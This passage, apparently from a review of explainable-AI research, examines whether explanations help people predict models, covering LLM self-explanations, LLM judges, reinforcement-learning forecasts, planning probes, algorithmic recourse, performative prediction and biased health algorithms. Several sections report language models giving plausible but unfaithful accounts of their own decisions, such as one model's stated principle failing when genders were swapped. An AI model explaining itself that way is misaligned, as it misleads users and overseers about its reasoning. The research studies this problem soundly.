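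The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings once again did worse when there was no message, but the difference disappeared when there was one.

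This counts against the hope that transparency will help users catch edge cases, since showing people the model's workings did the most harm on the inputs where they needed to step in. The message is only a partial remedy, because a person or another program must already have recognised the input as unusual.

Seeing the model's workings probably did help people predict what it would do with an unusual apartment, but did not help them object to it. People who saw no workings seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they predicted estimates that were too low. The workings were also useful for deliberately finding failures. The researchers chose the unusual apartments by looking at the model's large weight on bathrooms, although the same information distracted people who were pricing a series of apartments.

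### Language models that explain themselves

Readers can try to use a language model's plain-language explanation of one answer to predict its next. Mayne and colleagues tested whether such explanations help, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the two questions described real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. The model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation.

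Every model's explanations helped. The gain was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The last column below gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which the researchers call highly misleading:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
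| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

"Highly misleading" may be too harsh a label for some of these cases, because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too. But the label fits one example, in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, and its explanation was that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again, and would have had no reason to test the swap.

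Part of the overall gain came from correcting a simple bias in the predictors. When a model's answer had stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors with one. Knowing that a small change to an input won't matter is useful, but someone looking for edge cases mostly needs to know when a small change will alter the answer.

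People seem to gain much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 participants questions with GPT-4's answers, then asked them to predict its answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A study of this size can't reliably measure such a small effect. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

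People became much surer of predictions that had hardly improved, which is worrying. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

The participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, but struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. One of them wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers because the explanation compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs.

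### Information about the model or about the task

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the particular model that wrote it. It might just remind the reader of facts that any sensible model would use. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains, averaged over the three strongest models in each family:

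| Model family | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasise that a model's own explanations always helped more than another model's, and conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically solid, but the table shows that an explanation from another model, which had seen only the question and happened to give the same answer, provides about nine-tenths of the benefit. Different models may well decide such questions for similar reasons, in which case the other model's explanation could still be roughly accurate. It would help least where a model has a flaw that others don't share, which is what a tester wants to find.

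*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and considers self-explanations unlikely to reflect real introspection. It adds that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers worse. Random variation limits how well anyone can predict a model, but it doesn't account for most of the errors in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. A predictor who knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 91%, compared with the 35% achieved using explanations.

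The form of an explanation makes a large difference. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attributions with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three open models answered questions about short passages, and another language model, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. To put the attributions into words, the researchers used fixed phrases such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the ranges of gains across the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

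| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence or words, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A list of influential words, the text equivalent of a heat map, did not help here. Whole sentences helped because they gave the predictor enough context. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent English removed most of the benefit, another sign that an explanation can read well without being informative.

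Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning again came from information about the task. Reasoning from the model Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one successful case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor only had to apply this to the second question, about when that office was founded. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations were more useful than their reasoning. The questions in that study were about separate people rather than a shared passage, so the reasoning was less likely to contain the next answer. The reasoning was also more than five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

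### Judges that ignore the explanation

Most of these recent results come from language models acting as judges, because studies with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges can score well without using the explanations.

In one study, judges predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, judges scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. A judge can get at most 0.5 from the items the classifier got right, so to reach 0.7 it must also predict at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts probably confused both the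 judges and the classifier.

Adding explanations rarely changed the judges' predictions. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" to sensible terms like "teeth" and "D.D.S.". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as terms that counted against "dentist". Judges scored the same, 0.712, with either method. Explicitly telling a judge to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

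One remedy is to replace the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1", so that the judge can't answer from general knowledge. But Poché and colleagues found that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. They tested a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, because the judge could learn from it what the labels meant. They recommend that every such test include an empty explanation like this and more of the classifier's mistakes, and use harder tasks. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges couldn't easily work out the answer themselves. The judges were fairly small models of up to 15 billion parameters, so stronger ones may behave differently.

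The other 2026 studies compared the same judge with and without explanations, so these flaws don't cancel the gains, but they do make the size of the gains hard to interpret. Mayne and colleagues found gains of about 5 points for their two strongest predictors and 11 to 12 points for the other three. In the yes-or-no study by Hong and Roth, a weaker judge gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15, while people gained 2. The judges could also decline to guess, so explanations may have raised their scores partly by making them willing to answer. On questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips.

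Explanations also made these judges less likely to repeat GPT-4's original answer when that answer was wrong. The researchers treat this as a helpful correction. However, the judges' task was to predict GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, so this result may only mean that the explanations helped the judges find the right answer themselves.

### Ordinary and unusual inputs

Most of the measured gains are for ordinary inputs. Mayne and colleagues took their changed inputs from real records to keep them plausible and close to the originals. The normalised gain fell as they increased the number of features allowed to differ from one to three to five. This suggests that an explanation becomes less useful as the new case moves away from the one it explains, but they measured this for only one model. A distant record also isn't necessarily a rare one, since two typical patients can differ in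 five features.

The study with 28 people supports the same conclusion, though it collected only 100 predictions for each kind of question. When a follow-up question added a helpful fact to the original, people predicted correctly 76% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. When it reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king, they were correct 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

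Hase and Bansal also used some very odd inputs, with phrases no real film review would contain, such as "vibrant with devoid events". They kept these inputs because a model will respond to them in some way, but they did not compare the gains on natural and unnatural wording. The apartment experiments did separate typical from unusual cases. However, they included only two or three unusual apartments, mainly to see whether people would correct the model.

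None of these studies compared how much the same explanations improve predictions on common and rare inputs. Such a test would need many inputs of both kinds, with the model wrong equally often on each. Otherwise, a participant could score well by assuming the model gets every rare input wrong, without learning anything from the explanation.

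## Explaining an action by the outcomes an agent expects

In all of these tests, people tried to predict a system's next output. The third claim in the 2021 proposal concerns what happens after that output, which most explanations leave out. But some systems store an estimate of what will follow, which they use to choose between actions. Reading that estimate would give people a forecast of an action's consequences before the system acts.

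These systems are agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which can be negative) and reaches a new state. Over many attempts, it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Many agents store a value, called Q, for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

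r₀ is the immediate reward, and the later terms are the rewards that follow if the agent then behaves as usual. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q. Its "expectation" of these rewards is only a stored estimate of their total.

### Splitting a value into outcomes

Two actions can have the same Q and very different consequences. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 10, hitting a hazard costs 50, and nothing else matters:

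| Action | Expected visits to the goal | Expected visits to the hazard | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

If γ is 1 and each attempt ends at the first goal or hazard, the visits are probabilities. The agent has no reason to prefer either action, but a person might well object to a 10% chance of disaster.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proposed storing the expected visits as well as Q. Their "belief map" H records how often the agent expects to reach each outcome after an action, with later visits discounted by γ. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives back the value:

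Q(s, a) = sum over outcomes of H(s, a, outcome) × reward(outcome)

The calculation can't be reversed to recover the expected outcomes from Q, because a Q of 3 fits both rows of the table and countless others. Yau and colleagues prove this with a fork where both paths lead to a reward of 2, so the value at the fork is 2 whichever path the agent will take. They also found a case in a taxi game where the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes.

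The agent therefore has to learn the visits during training. Whenever it updates Q, it makes a matching update to H:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q there, and α sets the size of the update. The 1 replaces the reward r and counts one visit to the current state and action. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent earns the goal's reward of 10 for the first time. Q rises from 0 to 5 and the expected visits rise from 0 to 0.5, so they still match, because 0.5 × 10 = 5. If both tables start at zero, they match throughout training.

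The proof rules out recovering the visits from Q alone, but a developer with a good simulator could run the finished agent many times and count where it ends up. Those counts of what would happen can differ from the belief map, which shows what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map overestimated how often taking another card would lead to going bust, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. The map could help a developer find this fault, but it would be misleading as a forecast of the game.

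The method is best suited to small problems. If a neural network estimates the visits, they may not match Q, and Yau and colleagues warn that people might then attribute the wrong intention to the agent.

### When each outcome should happen

Expected visits also don't show *when* something will happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of an event at each future step. The method learns expected totals over longer and longer periods and subtracts each from the next. If the expected number of pick-ups is 0.2 over a taxi's first four steps and 0.7 over its first five, the probability of a pick-up at the fifth step is 0.5 (with γ equal to 1).

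They tested this on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. The explanations therefore revealed a threshold where a small change in fuel would greatly change the taxi's behaviour. In another state, the explanations showed that the taxi's preferred move carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel, and that the alternative was about as risky.

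The taxi's world was simple enough that the true probabilities could be calculated. The forecasts were accurate on average, but the worst errors were large, particularly for actions the taxi would not choose. For drop-offs, the worst error averaged 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. For ordinary moves, the figures were 0.28 and 0.78. Errors for unchosen actions matter because anyone who asks why the taxi didn't do something else needs a forecast for one of those actions.

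### Comparing an action with an alternative

People often want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. An answer that compares the two is called a contrastive explanation. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, described how to produce one for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster:

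1. The user suggests another route, such as going right until the agent reaches a wall and then going up.
2. The method temporarily raises the Q of the suggested actions, so that the agent follows the suggestion and then returns to its usual behaviour.
3. A model of the environment simulates both routes.
4. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms a user can understand, such as "next to the monster".
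5. The explanation lists the consequences that only one of the routes would have.

Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the basic form of the method for simulating only the most likely course of events. For action A in the table, it would show the agent reaching the goal and omit the 10% chance of hitting the hazard. Safety testers often need to know about the less likely outcomes.

In a pilot study with 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations of an agent's whole strategy to explanations of single actions, and liked plenty of information. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's actions. Later evidence on contrastive explanations is mixed. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and never did worse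 with them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents that follow explicit beliefs and goals and don't learn. Contrastive explanations increased people's trust and their sense of understanding, but in some scenarios people who got full explanations were less confident in the system than people who got none.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They drew a graph of causes and effects for an agent playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies. In the graph, supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The researchers specified which factors affect which others, and the method learned the size of each effect from the agent's experience. When a user asked why the agent hadn't built barracks,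 the explanation was that it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups, who watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct answer scored 2, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Short causal chain | 10.90 |
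| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Variables the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Only the short causal chain led to significantly better predictions than no explanation. People who saw it got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people who saw none. This result is better than most in the studies of classifiers, perhaps because a chain of causes also applies to new moments in the same game. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine several chains to predict new behaviour. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

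Having to draw the graph by hand is a serious weakness if the aim is to find unforeseen consequences, because the explanation can't include a consequence that nobody put in the graph. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 extension that doesn't require people to know the causal structure beforehand. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) goes beyond single actions. Its participants predicted whether a group of agents would carry out certain tasks, and which ones, and did better with explanations that separated certain from uncertain features than with a baseline method.

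### Plans inside a game-playing network

A network's activations contain far more information than a single Q value, so they may hold a forecast even if nobody trained the agent to report one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a forecast in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

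The agent had no separate model of the game. The researchers trained probes to predict from its activations the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did much better than similar ones that were given only the board. Plotted as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though the plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

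To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then changed the network's activations to favour the long route. Changes at the last layer made the agent solve the puzzle by walking the long route 98.8% of the time, and by pushing the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

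In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a network of this kind plans. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can form. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of the game's rules.

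Reading an agent's plans can greatly improve predictions of its actions. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of their agents was MuZero, which learns a model of the game and tries out sequences of moves in it before acting. Access to its plans raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. For two agents that don't plan explicitly, including one of the same type that Bush and colleagues studied, access to the activations helped only moderately. But running those two agents in an accurate learned simulator gave better predictions than reading MuZero's plans did. Looking inside the agent may therefore be unnecessary if a good simulator is available.

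### Planned rhymes

Language models can also represent words well before they write them, although a planned word is a forecast only of the model's own text, not of how that text will affect anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break before the second line, the description of the model's activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction.

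Roughly half of the attempts worked, and one changed the ending from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although this worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens. The experiment shows that the representation influences the rhyme, but it covers only one couplet, and someone reading the description could not be sure that the model would follow the plan.

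A word can also be predictable from a model's activations without the model having planned for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the later numbers in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, although continuing it takes no planning. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it. The open model Qwen3-14B meets this standard on a simple task: given "Someone who handles financial records is", it represents "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a".

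On couplets, the same model met only half of the standard. Changing its representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words had. Someone reading the model's activations might therefore predict the rhyme but learn little about the rest of the line.

Findings differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme emerges at the line break in larger models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models on 8,640 lines and could change the rhyme only by intervening where the model wrote it, not at the line break. The paper doesn't rule out a plan in a form its tools can't detect, and it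 cites the original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found features for a planned word in only about half of its poems. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these methods show the agent's own forecast, which comes from its training and may be wrong in situations it hasn't met. In the table version of the belief map, an outcome that never occurred in training has exactly zero expected visits. Suppose an agent has tried action A 20 times, with a 10% chance of hitting the hazard each time. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it has never hit the hazard. Its map would then match its Q perfectly but show no hazard, and would give A a value of roughly 9 when the true value is 3.

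Ruggeri and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their taxi. Most of their method's errors were underestimates, which they attribute to starting every estimate at zero. The underestimates are likely to be largest for events with the least training data, which include rare accidents.

Chung and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's model of the world is poor. They made the model smaller, added random failures to the agent's moves, or hid its exact position. The smaller model predicted that a box would pass through a wall. MuZero's plans were still generally a better guide to its actions than simulating the other agents in an equally poor model, because an agent can follow a plan even if it predicts the results badly. Plans were not consistently better for predicting events, which are closer to what the 2021 proposal was meant to forecast.

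In these tests, the researchers tried to predict whether the agent would stand on a marked square within five steps. Even with good models, the activations of the two agents that don't plan explicitly didn't help predict this. The square had no effect on the reward, so the agents had probably learned to ignore it. MuZero's plans did help, because the researchers had trained its model to reproduce the whole board, including parts that didn't affect the score.

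## Predicting effects outside the model

MuZero had a model of its surroundings that researchers could read, but a bank's loan classifier or a hospital's risk score usually has none. Someone who could follow every step of the classifier's calculation would know why it rejected an applicant, but not how the rejection will affect them. To predict that, they need a causal model (a description of how a change in one thing changes others) of the people and institutions that the decision affects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that judging any AI system by its consequences requires understanding both the system and how its actions change the world.

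### What a pay rise does to a loan application

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which the model is completely transparent. A bank approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The score is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so the bank rejects the application. A counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had earned $25,000 more or had $5,000 more in savings.

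Now suppose that people like this applicant save 30% of their income. A pay rise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and the new score would be 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of income adds

1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points

so the applicant can make up the missing 25,000 points with a rise of $10,000. The 1 and the 5 come from the bank's model, and an explanation could reveal both. The 0.3 describes how people save, and nobody could learn it by studying the bank's model. If people saved only 10% of their income, the same rise would add 15,000 points and the bank would reject the applicant again. The $25,000 figure is a correct description of the model, because it answers what the bank would decide if income changed and savings stayed the same. The $10,000 figure is a prediction about the world. (It ignores timing, since the applicant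 would need about a year to save the extra $3,000.)

Karimi and colleagues calculate such predictions in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to the applicant. Saving 30% of $75,000 gives $22,500, so the other $2,500 must come from something else.
2. Change the income to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on income, keeping the $2,500 fixed. Savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

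Algorithmic recourse is the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. One method searches for the action that leads to approval with the least effort.

Advice that ignores these links can also fail completely. A model might predict that rice would yield more in a higher field if nothing else changed, but a field 100 metres higher is about 1°C colder on average, which could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any of the model's other inputs.

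They also tried their method on German credit data, for 50 people whom a classifier had labelled risky. Following counterfactual explanations would have taken 39% more effort on average than following the causal method's advice with one type of classifier, and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Nobody followed either kind of advice. The researchers assumed which variables affect which others and estimated the size of each effect from data, so the savings are real only if that causal model is right.

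### Decisions that change the next round of data

The loan example treats the bank's model as fixed, but banks retrain their models on data that partly reflects the old model's decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

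In ordinary machine learning, the data comes from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution shifts with the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

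Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which we can turn into a toy loan market. Suppose 70% of a high-risk group would default at ordinary interest rates. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for this group, and the bank sets its interest rates accordingly, which raises the actual default rate to 0.7 + 0.25θ. The first model learns from data collected at ordinary rates, so it predicts 70%:

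| Model | Predicted default rate | Default rate once in use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.25% |
| Third | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| Stable point | 76.67% | 76.67% |

At the stable point the predictions are exactly right, so a bank that monitored only their accuracy would find nothing wrong. Yet the predictions themselves raise the high-risk group's default rate by nearly 7 percentage points. They lower the low-risk group's rate by the same amount, because its members get cheaper loans. An explanation of the model could give θ exactly, but not the 0.25, which describes how borrowers respond to higher interest.

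A bank that took these effects into account could make things worse for the high-risk group. The model with the lowest average squared error on the data it produces has θ = 0.4. It predicts that 90% of the group will default, and 80% do. Its error is still lower than at the stable point (0.170 against 0.179), because the outcomes are more lopsided and so easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining stabilizes like this if the data responds weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape, but can fail to stabilize otherwise. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, then discusses whether such predictions are worth having.

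Explanations can set off the same process. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model favours applicants who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a rejected applicant might be advised to do more there. But some tools post daily updates automatically, and if many applicants use them, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill. After retraining, the model no longer favours GitHub activity and rejects the people who followed the advice.

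König and colleagues simulated this with several kinds of data, including a college admissions model fitted to real records. In the admissions case, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations by nearly 80%. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues did just as badly, because it also looks for the easiest way to change the model's answer, whether or not the applicant becomes better qualified. Acceptance rates did not fall for people who got advice aimed at improving their qualifications. The researchers deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones, so the 80% figure is a possible outcome rather than an estimate of the usual one.

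Advice to get a degree can fail even when the degree helps some people become qualified. In another example, 55% of the people who already have a degree are qualified. The model rejects only unqualified people without a degree, and if they all get one, only 18% of them become qualified. A degree is then a weaker sign that someone is qualified, and the retrained model may reject everyone who has one.

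### A model that is right about the wrong patients

A medical prediction can harm patients by leading to decisions that make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients had benefited most from it.

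Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the patients have each kind of tumour and that the hospital used to treat everyone. Six months later, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones were alive. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 30%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so its AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would think the model had improved.

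A model can also look less accurate because using it helped patients. If a hospital gives an effective treatment to the patients the model rates as most at risk, fewer of them fall ill than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, that if a model's predictions are well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes.

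A feature attribution for the radiotherapy model would highlight tumour growth, which a doctor would expect to matter, so it would pass the check that Reed and colleagues proposed for X-rays. To foresee the harm, the doctor would also need to know how the hospital planned to use the prediction and how each kind of tumour responds to treatment. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was easier to catch because it contradicted what doctors already believed.

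### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented real case involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctors for a decision.

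The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the programme was for people with complex health needs, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is one likely reason. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

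To check that the choice of target caused the bias, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest scores when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with costs reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

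An attribution alone would probably not have revealed this. It would likely have shown that past costs and diagnoses determined the score and that race played no part, which is accurate and sounds reassuring. If it had shown past spending outweighing diagnoses, someone might have asked whether equally sick patients spend the same, but answering that took health records that were not part of the model. The manufacturer already knew that the model predicted costs, so nobody needed XAI to find that out. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validation check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

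Checks on the data can be more useful here. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets. It identified the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, although somebody still had to think of measuring chronic conditions.

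A misleading target can also turn a correct explanation into a wrong conclusion. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses models that predict whether someone will commit another crime. Because nobody can observe all crimes, developers train these models to predict arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so a higher predicted risk of arrest is correct. But people in heavily policed areas are arrested more often for the same number of crimes, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other and may well commit fewer in future. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

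An attribution would correctly show that living in the heavily policed area raised the score. A judge who took the score as a measure of danger would draw the opposite of the right conclusion. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest leaving out any feature that, after accounting for the other features, is correlated with the target and the true outcome in opposite directions. Because developers don't observe the true outcome, they can rarely apply this rule from data alone and have to rely on a theory of how arrests come about.

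### What explanations can add to a forecast

An explanation can still help people decide what to find out. In the loan example, savings count five times as much as income, so the bank should measure people's savings rates especially carefully. An error of 0.1 in the savings rate changes the effect of each extra dollar of income by half a point. An explanation can also show that a decision depends on something people can fake, such as GitHub activity, which is a good reason to expect them to fake it.

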